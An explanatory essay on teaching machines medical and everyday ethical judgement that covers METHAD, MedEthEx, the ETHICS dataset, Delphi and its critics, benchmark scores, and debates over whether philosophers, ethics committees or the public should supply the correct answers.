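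At first, METHAD did badly on the question that MedEthEx answers. When fully competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they decline blood transfusions, its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label. If the label is 0, an output of 0.6 is a recommendation to treat the patient against her will, and METHAD could have made that recommendation for the woman with the blood infection.

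The mix of cases caused this. When a treatment promised a large gain at little risk, the label was nearly always in favour. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy nearly always favoured them too. The collection had too few refusals to teach the program that a competent patient's choice can override even an enormous benefit.

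MedEthEx learned this from a single case, in which a man refused an antibiotic on religious grounds, because its rule had to cover every example. METHAD is trained to match the labels as closely as possible across the whole collection, so a set of weights can score well overall while getting a rare kind of case badly wrong.

The group repaired the fault by adding more variations of cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor. In the paper's example of the retrained program, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. METHAD's recommendation first jumps towards intervening because the medical benefit is so large, then falls until the program advises against it. The refusal probably takes effect later because it has to pass through more nodes.

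This repair worked because the group already knew the right answer. The law protects a competent patient's right to refuse treatment, and most ethicists agree that it should. METHAD's error was also large and consistent, which made it easier to notice. A comparable error about compulsory psychiatric treatment would be much harder to notice in a collection with only three mental-health cases.

It also makes the 92 per cent for refusals, the best test result of any type, harder to interpret. The paper doesn't say whether the 69 cases include the altered copies, or whether copies of the same case appear in both the training set and the test set. If they do, the score partly measures how well METHAD handles near-duplicates of cases it was trained on.

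### Facts the program never receives

METHAD uses three of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard medical ethics textbook. It leaves out justice, which requires a fair distribution of medical resources but doesn't settle what is fair. Libertarians stress free choice, egalitarians equal access, utilitarians the greatest total well-being and communitarians the good of the community. Health systems differ in the same way. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget and makes treatment available to everyone, while the United States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries issued very different guidelines on who should get an intensive-care bed.

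A label about justice would therefore have taught METHAD one country's health policy as if it were ethics. The group left the principle out, so the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much. This is a reasonable choice for a pilot, but justice may still influence the labels. A committee that declines to continue futile treatment may be thinking partly of the next patient who needs the bed, in which case its verdict depends on a fact that none of the twenty questions records.

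Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The program can attribute the verdict only to the facts it has. Meier and colleagues give the example of their own system, METHAD. Without a question about lost quality of life, it would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient accepts and that extends life enough, even if the patient would spend the extra year in excruciating pain.

Another gap is that the questions the paper describes cover whether a patient is able to decide, but not whether her information is correct. The woman with the mistaken belief about her hospital bill is fully able to decide, so a user would probably enter full capacity, and the repaired program would advise accepting her refusal. MedEthEx handles her case better, through its autonomy score. METHAD also can't suggest talking to her again, since it only advises for or against treatment.

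Meier told Relias Media that the group never meant to build a product to replace human decisions, and that machine intelligence wasn't yet good enough to risk using it to judge real patients' cases. The paper suggests using METHAD to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on cases that nobody would take to a committee.

### Language models and clinical dilemmas

Eight months after METHAD appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers turned to language models. Their appeal to hospitals is partly financial. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* notes that even a small ethics consultation service has to recruit, fund and manage specialised staff.

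Meier's 2026 comparison discusses an early test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that her doctor thinks necessary. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. According to Meier, it treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as ethically equivalent to overriding them for the baby's sake. Only the second is arguably permissible, so ChatGPT mishandled a competent person's right to refuse treatment that affects only herself, as METHAD had before it was repaired.

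ChatGPT also didn't say what the doctor should do. Commercial chatbots often decline to give a definite ethical recommendation, and when Klugman asked Google's Gemini whether it could conduct an ethics consultation, it replied that it couldn't provide one in a hospital. METHAD always outputs a number but gives no argument for it, while chatbots give arguments that don't necessarily reflect what produced their answers. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite judgement and a justification, and thinks people should make the real decisions for now. He also warns against assuming that one model's faults will recur in its successors.

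BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on a written medical ethics test, better than the vast majority of the students, clinicians and medico-legal advisers who had taken it. But familiarity with standard answers helps on a test of standard problems. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* reports that when researchers from Mount Sinai in New York and the Rabin Medical Center in Israel altered some well-known ethics scenarios, AI models sometimes missed the change and gave the well-known answer.

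Few researchers have tried to teach a language model from real consultations. In one very small experiment, ChatGPT received one, two or five notes written by a hospital's ethics consultants and then wrote up a new case. Its write-ups didn't steadily improve with more notes. ChatGPT was only shown the notes in the conversation, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning on thousands of them would do.

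Most of the newer studies measure agreement instead. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three models wrote 1,248 difficult questions and answered all of them, and twelve physicians each answered a tenth. The models agreed with one another 76.8 per cent of the time. Physicians agreed with models about as often as they agreed with each other (57.9 and 55.9 per cent). *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 60 dilemmas and found 79 per cent agreement between them. This figure measures something different from METHAD's 75 per cent, because the study set no correct answers, and Mitsuyama and colleagues say their results don't establish whether the models were right. Their scenarios had a median length of 18 words, shorter than METHAD's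 list of questions.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used fuller cases. A language model drafted the dilemmas from cases in the medical literature, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. In one of the remaining 50, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against her will or discharge her. Twenty-five physicians chose an option in each case, and twelve models answered each case ten times.

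In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of the physicians. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent where the physicians were divided. A doctor who asked one of these models the same question again would get almost no hint that her colleagues disagree about it. METHAD, by contrast, could signal a borderline case with an output near 0.5.

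Chandak and colleagues also had eight physicians mark which values each option promotes or violates, a task much like scoring a case for MedEthEx. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark only 59 per cent of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a value was at stake, and seldom about whether the option promoted or violated it. Any program that relies on its users' scores, as MedEthEx does, is affected by this disagreement.

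## What changes when the examples number in the millions?

MedEthEx and METHAD both need a person to turn each case into numbers, but a language model can read it as a sentence. "Refusing antibiotics because I wrongly believe the hospital will bill me" includes the patient's mistaken belief, which had no column in the hospital's table. Anybody who can write can supply such cases, so builders can collect them by the hundred thousand. But they lose the readable rule, so nobody can trace a language model's answer back to a clause as MedEthEx's users could. A sentence also contains only the facts its writer thought to mention.

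### The ETHICS dataset

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in English. Four of its five parts draw on theories or concepts from moral philosophy. The fifth covers commonsense morality, the standards most people accept intuitively.

| Part | What the model must judge | Illustration | Agreement needed to keep an example |
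|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | red hair is no reason to treat a job applicant differently | 4 of 5 people |
| Deontology (duties) | whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses not walking it now | 4 of 5 |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character trait fits what someone did | holding a lift door for a stranger is polite | 3 of 3 |
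| Utilitarianism | which of two situations is more pleasant | biting into a sour apple beats eating a laundry pod | a majority of 7 |
| Commonsense morality | whether the narrator clearly did wrong | "I kicked my dog" is wrong | 4 of 5, or 95% of votes for long examples |

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. The long commonsense examples came from Reddit posts like those in Moral Compass, and each post needed at least 100 votes.

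Like the Andersons, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only clear cases. They avoided subjects such as mercy killing, and they count "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it. But they also tested whether models can recognise disputed cases, as a system must if it is to follow the Andersons' policy of leaving those cases to people. They collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split almost evenly, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one post of each kind, a model that guesses will pick out the disputed one half the time. The best of the three models did so 69 per cent of the time, and the other two 58 and 56 per cent. Training on agreed cases gave these models, at least, little ability to recognise disputed ones.

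People in different countries seem to agree fairly well on the clear cases. When English-speaking workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test examples, their majority verdicts matched 93.9 per cent of the original labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences.

### A harder test, and the first scores

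A model can often guess a label from the words alone. If "stole" appears mostly in examples of wrongdoing, a model can score well by reacting to that word, but it will then misjudge someone who stole a glance. To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for pairs of examples that differ by a few words but have different labels, such as a man who holds the lift door and a man who presses the button to close it. They also built a second test set, the Hard Test, from the candidate examples on which two small language models did worst. To find these, they trained the models on four fifths of the candidates, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with different splits.

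The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test and 47.9 per cent on the Hard Test after fine-tuning. The much larger GPT-3, which only saw some examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3 and 32.3 per cent. These averages look low partly because, in the justice, deontology and virtue parts, a model gets credit only if it judges a whole group of related examples correctly. A model that guesses on four yes-or-no examples gets all four right one time in sixteen. On commonsense morality, where every example is scored separately, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4 per cent on the ordinary test and 63.4 per cent on the Hard Test.

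This drop suggests that the models relied on shortcuts, but its size is hard to interpret. BERT-base scored 48.7 per cent on the hard commonsense examples, slightly below chance. One of the two filtering models was a compressed version of BERT, so the filter selected examples that models like BERT get wrong. It would also tend to select mislabelled examples, because a good model's correct answers to those are marked wrong.

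Individual answers show the weakness more plainly. For the utilitarian part, a model learns to give each situation s a pleasantness score, U(s). If people find s₁ more pleasant than s₂, training reduces the error

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where σ is an S-shaped curve like METHAD's, so the error shrinks as the score of s₁ rises above that of s₂. After this training, RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It also rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. In the commonsense part, BERT-base put the probability of wrongdoing at 55 per cent for a narrator who advised Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". When the researchers changed her name to Ruth, it fell to 46 per cent, which reverses the verdict.

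Hendrycks and colleagues thought their dataset was large enough to test what a model had already learned about ethics, but too small to teach a model ethics soundly. Delphi was an attempt to teach ethics with more than ten times as many examples.

### Delphi and its textbook

Delphi is a language model trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. Researchers mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI developed it and released it in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give the fullest account of it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They trace the idea to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements on many cases and look for patterns in them.

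Their training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgements. They assembled it from datasets that already existed:

| Source | Content | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | everyday situations with rules of thumb about them | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | social media posts, marked for offensive implications | 28,000 |
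| ETHICS | the short commonsense examples | 21,000 |
| Scruples | pairs of actions, with a verdict on which is less ethical | not counted in the 1.7 million |

The 1.7 million entries come from a smaller number of separate human verdicts. The researchers turned the rule of thumb "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into two statements, one for Delphi to accept and one, with "rude" in place of "kind", for it to reject. They also turned statements into questions, combined actions with situations and intentions, and varied the punctuation and grammar. This teaches a model to handle different wordings, but it adds no new moral opinions. Nearly nine tenths of the entries come from a single source.

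Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from an existing model called Unicorn. A team that included three of them had made Unicorn by training T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues chose Unicorn because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. To judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, a model must be able to predict what would happen to the child.

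Delphi has three modes. In the free-form mode, the user describes a situation and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a phrase such as "it is rude". In the yes-or-no mode, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees. In the third mode, which uses Scruples, Delphi compares two actions. The 2025 paper covers only the first two modes.

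### What the extra examples bought

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples it had not been trained on. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi's answers passed 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, 79.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a model to predict moral judgements, and that models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3's score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included up to thirty worked examples. So few examples can hardly have taught it much ethics. They probably showed it what kind of answer the test requires, which Delphi had learned from the whole Norm Bank. Knowing this may also explain some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4, which received no examples.

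Delphi also did well with only a small part of the Norm Bank. Trained on a thousandth of the examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy. Trained on all of them in the same experiment, it reached 93.2 per cent, so about a thousand times as much data roughly halved the errors. Most of what Delphi needed was apparently in the base model already. More varied examples also improved accuracy. Training on a mixture of plain acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7 per cent, compared with 87.1 for plain acts alone, even though the mixed set was a seventh of the size.

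Delphi is most impressive in how it handles context. It classes "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classes mowing the lawn late at night as rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations in which added details change a familiar act, and Delphi was 16.1 per cent more accurate on them than GPT-3. When a detail made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it moved by the right amount.

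A model that only reacted to words like "child" or "friend" could not do this. But the researchers chose the situations themselves, and most combine everyday acts with everyday circumstances. These examples show that Delphi can recombine what it has learned, but they are weaker evidence of how well it judges new kinds of situations.

With 100 extra training examples for each part of ETHICS, Delphi did better than the models it was built on, including on theories that the Norm Bank doesn't cover separately. It also helped a story-writing program choose sentences that readers rated as kinder and fairer, without making the writing worse.

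### Errors and biases

Anyone could question Delphi on a public website, and people sent it more than four million queries, according to a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Some queries exposed mistakes that people would rarely make. Delphi gave wrong answers to "Mass genocide for greater good" and to some queries about race, such as "black people walking towards you at night".

Jiang and colleagues then tested for bias more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was highest, at 6 per cent, for groups defined by wealth or social class, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per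 cent. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, and rejected them because poor people are often denied their rights. Even with "should", it rejected some rights for homeless people and for people from North Korea.

The Norm Bank's annotators were mostly educated, white and American, and this affects Delphi's answers about other countries. Delphi correctly classed kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam. But it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider this unclean.

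To reduce these errors, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the website, many about race, gender and other social identities, and asked at least three annotators to correct Delphi's answers. The retrained model, Delphi+, rejected 0.7 per cent of the human-rights statements, about half as many as before. Like the repair to METHAD, this worked because the researchers knew which errors to look for and which answers they wanted.

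### The case against Delphi

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) examined the first version of Delphi and concluded that no such system is safe, however accurate.

They object that a short piece of text is a poor substitute for a situation. People resolve some dilemmas differently when they face them in virtual reality than when they read about them. A phrase can also be ambiguous. In "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of Delphi's own examples, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. The objection also applies to the woman with the infection, because "Refusing antibiotics" leaves out whether she can decide for herself, the fact on which MedEthEx's rule most depends. Jiang and colleagues can answer that Delphi adjusts its verdict as the user adds details. That helps a user who already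 knows which details matter, but Delphi can't prompt the user for missing ones.

Talat and colleagues also point out that many of the judgements aren't moral. Delphi labels drinking soy milk bad if you are allergic to soy, which is advice about health. Its answer is "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, though the first is a religious matter and the second a medical one. Jiang and colleagues say they included social norms on purpose, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. This is a fair defence of including judgements about manners, such as that throwing a meatball is rude, but it doesn't cover the soy milk, since someone who ignores an allergy breaks neither kind of rule. Delphi's accuracy therefore partly measures practical common sense.

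The deepest disagreement is about averaging people's moral judgements. Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi at best approximates a poll of its annotators at the time they answered. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average can come close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no equivalent measurement, and a majority can be badly wrong. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in much of Europe, and a model trained to match opinion there could reproduce it. Societies have corrected such views through argument, but nobody has argued for the average of a crowd's answers or has to defend it when challenged. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". The crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements, but not for the output of a model trained on them.

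Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes opinion and doesn't prescribe. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, without endorsing it, and they say Delphi isn't ready to guide people's decisions. They also cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds substantial moral agreement across societies. Talat and colleagues had anticipated the claim that Delphi only describes opinion. They argued that Delphi prescribes because it outputs "it's wrong" instead of "most of our annotators would call this wrong".

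Better wording could fix that problem. The human-rights test is harder to reconcile with a purely descriptive aim, because Jiang and colleagues count every rejected right as an error, whatever the annotators might have said about it. Siding with human rights over opinion seems right, but it is a moral position. People have defended that position in public, and Talat and colleagues find that kind of defense missing from an average.

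### Adding principles

Jiang and colleagues largely accept that the crowd's view needs correcting. Their 2025 paper describes Delphi-Hybrid, a system that adds principles, as Rawls did with his own method when he reached a similar conclusion.

Delphi-Hybrid splits a situation into parts and rephrases it, and Delphi judges the whole situation, each part and each rephrasing. Another model infers likely facts about the situation, such as that the person meant to protect a child. Delphi-Hybrid uses these facts to apply ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". Because the resulting judgements often conflict, it searches for the most consistent set. Keeping Delphi's judgement of the whole situation or a rephrasing adds 3 points, and keeping a judgement of a part or from a rule adds 1. Each conflict that the set avoids adds another point. The majority of the judgements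 kept decides the answer.

Suppose Delphi rates a terrible act acceptable as the user worded it but rates two rephrasings of it wrong, and two rules also forbid it. Keeping all five judgements earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 points. Dropping the original verdict loses 3 points but gains 4 for avoiding its four conflicts, for a total of 12. The program therefore drops it and classes the act as wrong.

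On a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the website, Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi, but on the Norm Bank it was 2 per cent less accurate. Users can also see which judgements produced an answer and change a rule they disagree with, which partly meets the demand for norms that people can contest. But with these weights, a single rule can't overturn a verdict that Delphi gives consistently, so it probably wouldn't correct a prejudice that appears however the question is phrased. Someone also has to choose the rules, and Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's to show that the method works, not because they endorse them.

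### General-purpose models on the same tests

Newer chat models do well on the easy part of ETHICS without being trained only on a bank of judged examples. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared ways of prompting four models on a small set of brief commonsense dilemmas from ETHICS. GPT-4.1 judged 96 per cent correctly with its best prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 94 per cent with no examples in the prompt. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In 2020, RoBERTa-large needed fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples to reach 90 per cent on the commonsense part. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and ETHICS has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen some of its examples in pretraining.

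Asking a model to work through a thought experiment, or to correct its first answer, used far more text and lowered its accuracy on these dilemmas. This is understandable, since the test consists of short cases that most people find obvious.

Models do less well beyond these brief dilemmas. GPT-4o averaged only about 70 per cent on *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS. On a small set from Scruples, the best accuracies in *ProMoral-Bench* were only about 60 to 66 per cent. ETHICS keeps a Reddit post only if nearly all voters agree about it, while Scruples includes many posts on which they disagree, so some of the models' errors on Scruples may be disagreements with a narrow majority.

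## Who should decide which answers are correct?

Two bioethicists supplied most of the correct answers for MedEthEx. METHAD's came from textbook editors and a university ethics team, and those in ETHICS came from paid workers and Reddit voters. In each case the builders chose these people, and choosing others could have taught the program something different.

### Three choices before the first verdict

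Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, divides the problem into three choices in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Designers have to decide whose ethical views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine the results into a single view (aggregation). Baum argues that designers can't stay neutral by making a machine follow the ethics of society, because society has no single ethical view and what the machine follows depends partly on these three choices.

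Suppose the hospital's nine-member committee votes five to four against accepting the drowsy patient's refusal yet (case D). The hospital then adds three former patients, who would all accept it, and the vote becomes seven to five for accepting. Nobody changed their mind or offered a new argument, but the label changed because the hospital changed who has a say. The wording of the question and the voting method can also change a label.

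The same applies to builders who appoint a panel of philosophers and never consult the public. They have taken the position that the public's views don't count here, or count for less. That position may be correct, but it is an ethical one, and the builders need to defend it like any other.

### Being right and being entitled to decide

A builder can choose people to judge answers because they are likely to answer correctly or because they are entitled to decide, and these reasons often favour different people. An excellent ethicist might know exactly what the woman with the blood infection should do, but the woman is still entitled to refuse the antibiotics, even if refusing is a mistake. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the conclusion that people should be in charge because they know better.

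How much a panel's right to decide matters depends on what the program does. MedEthEx only advises, so a hospital can reasonably look for the people most likely to be right and leave the decision to the doctor and the patient. A program that ranks patients for a kidney transplant has power over people who can't opt out. They can fairly ask who gave the panel that power, even if its answers are good.

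### Do philosophers judge cases better?

Academic ethicists have the most obvious claim to be right. They know the standard arguments and have practice at noticing when two judgements conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite some evidence that philosophers are also skilled at reasoning more generally. Philosophers do unusually well on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and in one study philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. If this skill carries over to moral cases, it should at least protect ethicists from influences that nobody would defend, such as the order in which they read the cases.

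Schwitzgebel and Cushman first tested whether the order of cases affects philosophers' moral judgments by using variants of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. People who read Push first tend to judge it harshly and then judge Switch harshly too. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports order effects of similar size among professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two cases as morally equivalent when Switch came first, and 73 per cent when Push came first. For the 91 respondents with a philosophy doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent.

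The 2015 study tested expertise under more favorable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated Switch and either Push or Drop, a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Then they chose between two programs for a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar pair of scenarios involved a nuclear accident.

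| What varied | Answer counted | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, all participants | Push and Switch equivalent | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Order, all participants | Drop and Switch equivalent | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Order, ethics specialists | the two cases equivalent | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Wording, philosophers | choose the risky program | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
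| Wording, others | choose the risky program | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find that expertise or reflection reduced these effects. Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants on the trolley cases but were swayed just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, and those who said their opinions had been stable beforehand, were also swayed just as much. Specialists in ethics even appeared more sensitive to order than other philosophers, although that difference could be due to chance.

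Most of the philosophers preferred the safe program when asked about people "saved" and the risky one when asked about people who "die". A dataset labeled by majority vote could therefore record either answer as the experts' verdict, depending on which verb the case uses. The average rating for flipping the switch also changed, from slightly good when participants saw the case first to slightly bad when they saw it second.

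The answers could be defended as reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program more attractive under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing presumably know the numbers are meant exactly, and that if Mandel's explanation were right, the effect should have been just as strong in the second scenario each person read. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved towards those people give under the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had anchored them.

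Later evidence is slightly more favorable to ethicists. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their stricter standard, the philosophers were swayed only by whether outcomes were described as people being saved or people dying. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers saved or the fisherman killed. But the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and was far smaller than the gap between chess masters and beginners. Wiegmann also conceded that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

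These experiments tested individuals who answered strange cases alone in a minute or two. A panel that spends an hour on a case about a patient refusing treatment may do better, but none of the studies tested this. However, builders often collect labels the way the experiments did, from one person reading a short description on a screen. They can at least randomise the order of the cases, present each case in more than one wording, and set aside the verdicts that change.

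Asking experts for their principles may not avoid the problem. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch before Push, but only 46 per cent after reading Push first. He suspects that some of them chose a principle to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result (59 and 62 per cent), though philosophers' views on another principle, about harming people face to face, did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop. There is therefore much stronger evidence that irrelevant details affect experts' verdicts than that they affect experts' principles.

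### Moral expertise and deference

Philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who reasons well, understands moral concepts and has time to gather the facts is more likely to reach a sound conclusion than someone who lacks these advantages. That general claim is hard to deny, but the experts are hard to identify because nobody can check their disputed verdicts against a measurement. People with doctorates in ethics know the arguments about abortion, for example, but they defend opposite conclusions.

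The experiments show that philosophers share certain biases with everybody else, but philosophers may still be right more often overall. Given these biases, it is unwise to assume that a trained philosopher's first reaction to a case is more reliable than another educated person's. Ethicists probably contribute more by finding the relevant features of a case and exposing contradictions, as GenEth's ethicist did, than by voting on answers.

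Even if moral experts exist, it doesn't follow that others should defer to them. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people should aim at moral understanding, which includes grasping why an act is wrong and being able to apply that reason to other cases. A junior doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment only because an ethicist told her to may do the right thing, but she has learned little about what to do when the next patient is delirious. A doctor who follows a program trained on ethicists' verdicts is even worse off, because she can't ask the ethicists follow-up questions.

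People sometimes have good reason to distrust their own judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. If a program trained on sounder judgements disagreed with him, he would have a reason to pause and perhaps ring a colleague, even if the program didn't fully explain its answer. Using the program this way is easier to defend than simply obeying it.

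### Committees and consultants

Unlike lone philosophers, members of professional ethics committees discuss real cases with one another, so a nurse can correct a lawyer's picture of what a treatment involves. This gives the committees a claim to decide which answers are correct. A hospital committee's official role also gives it some entitlement to decide, as well as some experience.

Agreement within a committee, however, doesn't show that another committee would agree. In a survey published in 1993, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking gave ethics consultants the same written cases of patients in a persistent vegetative state, and the consultants' recommendations differed. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) followed up that survey. These patients can't express a wish, so theirs is the kind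 of case that families bring to a consultant. A program trained on one consultant's answers would learn that consultant's position on when to stop treatment.

*Clinical Ethics Consultation* compared how two American and two Japanese experts analysed a case of Alzheimer's disease. All four worked by building consensus among the people involved, but the Americans and the Japanese made different recommendations and assessed the patient's surrogate and the possible treatments differently. Four people are too few to separate national differences from personal ones. Still, the study shows that consultants can share a method and reach different answers, which is a reason to doubt that a shared professional method is a sign of reliable labels.

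Some consultants follow what the profession calls the facilitation model, in which they help the parties reach their own agreement and don't have to give a recommendation. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice*, studied more than ten years of such consultations at a German university hospital and described an "astonishing lack of evidence in the whole field" of ethics consultation. A builder who keeps only the consultations that ended in a recommendation has a selected sample, and may have to guess what the parties decided in the rest.

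Staff who work with ethics consultants have mixed opinions of them. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports a survey at one American medical centre, where the median rating for effectiveness was 71 out of 100 among physicians and 61 among nurses. Ratings varied widely in both groups. The reasons staff gave for not calling again included disagreement with the advice and uneven quality among the consultants. These ratings measure satisfaction, so a consultant who gives correct but unwelcome advice may score badly.

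Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that committees often lack time to review the facts, that members listen more readily to some colleagues than to others with equally good points, and that groups slip into groupthink. They also object that a committee's values may differ from those of the community around the hospital, and that the public, which pays for public hospitals, has some right to have its values represented.

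### The public and the Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what the public thinks is the Moral Machine, the website about malfunctioning self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories, and published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each decision, a person chose which of two groups the car should spare. The groups could differ in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally. Because the website varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of being spared.

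Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster included much of Latin America along with France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. People in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than people in the other two, and a stronger one for sparing women.

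This makes "the public" an awkward source of labels for a car or chatbot sold worldwide. A company could train a separate system for each cluster, but then a pensioner's protection would depend on where the car was bought. Or it could average the clusters and produce a view that no region holds. Even within a region, the participants were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, educated men.

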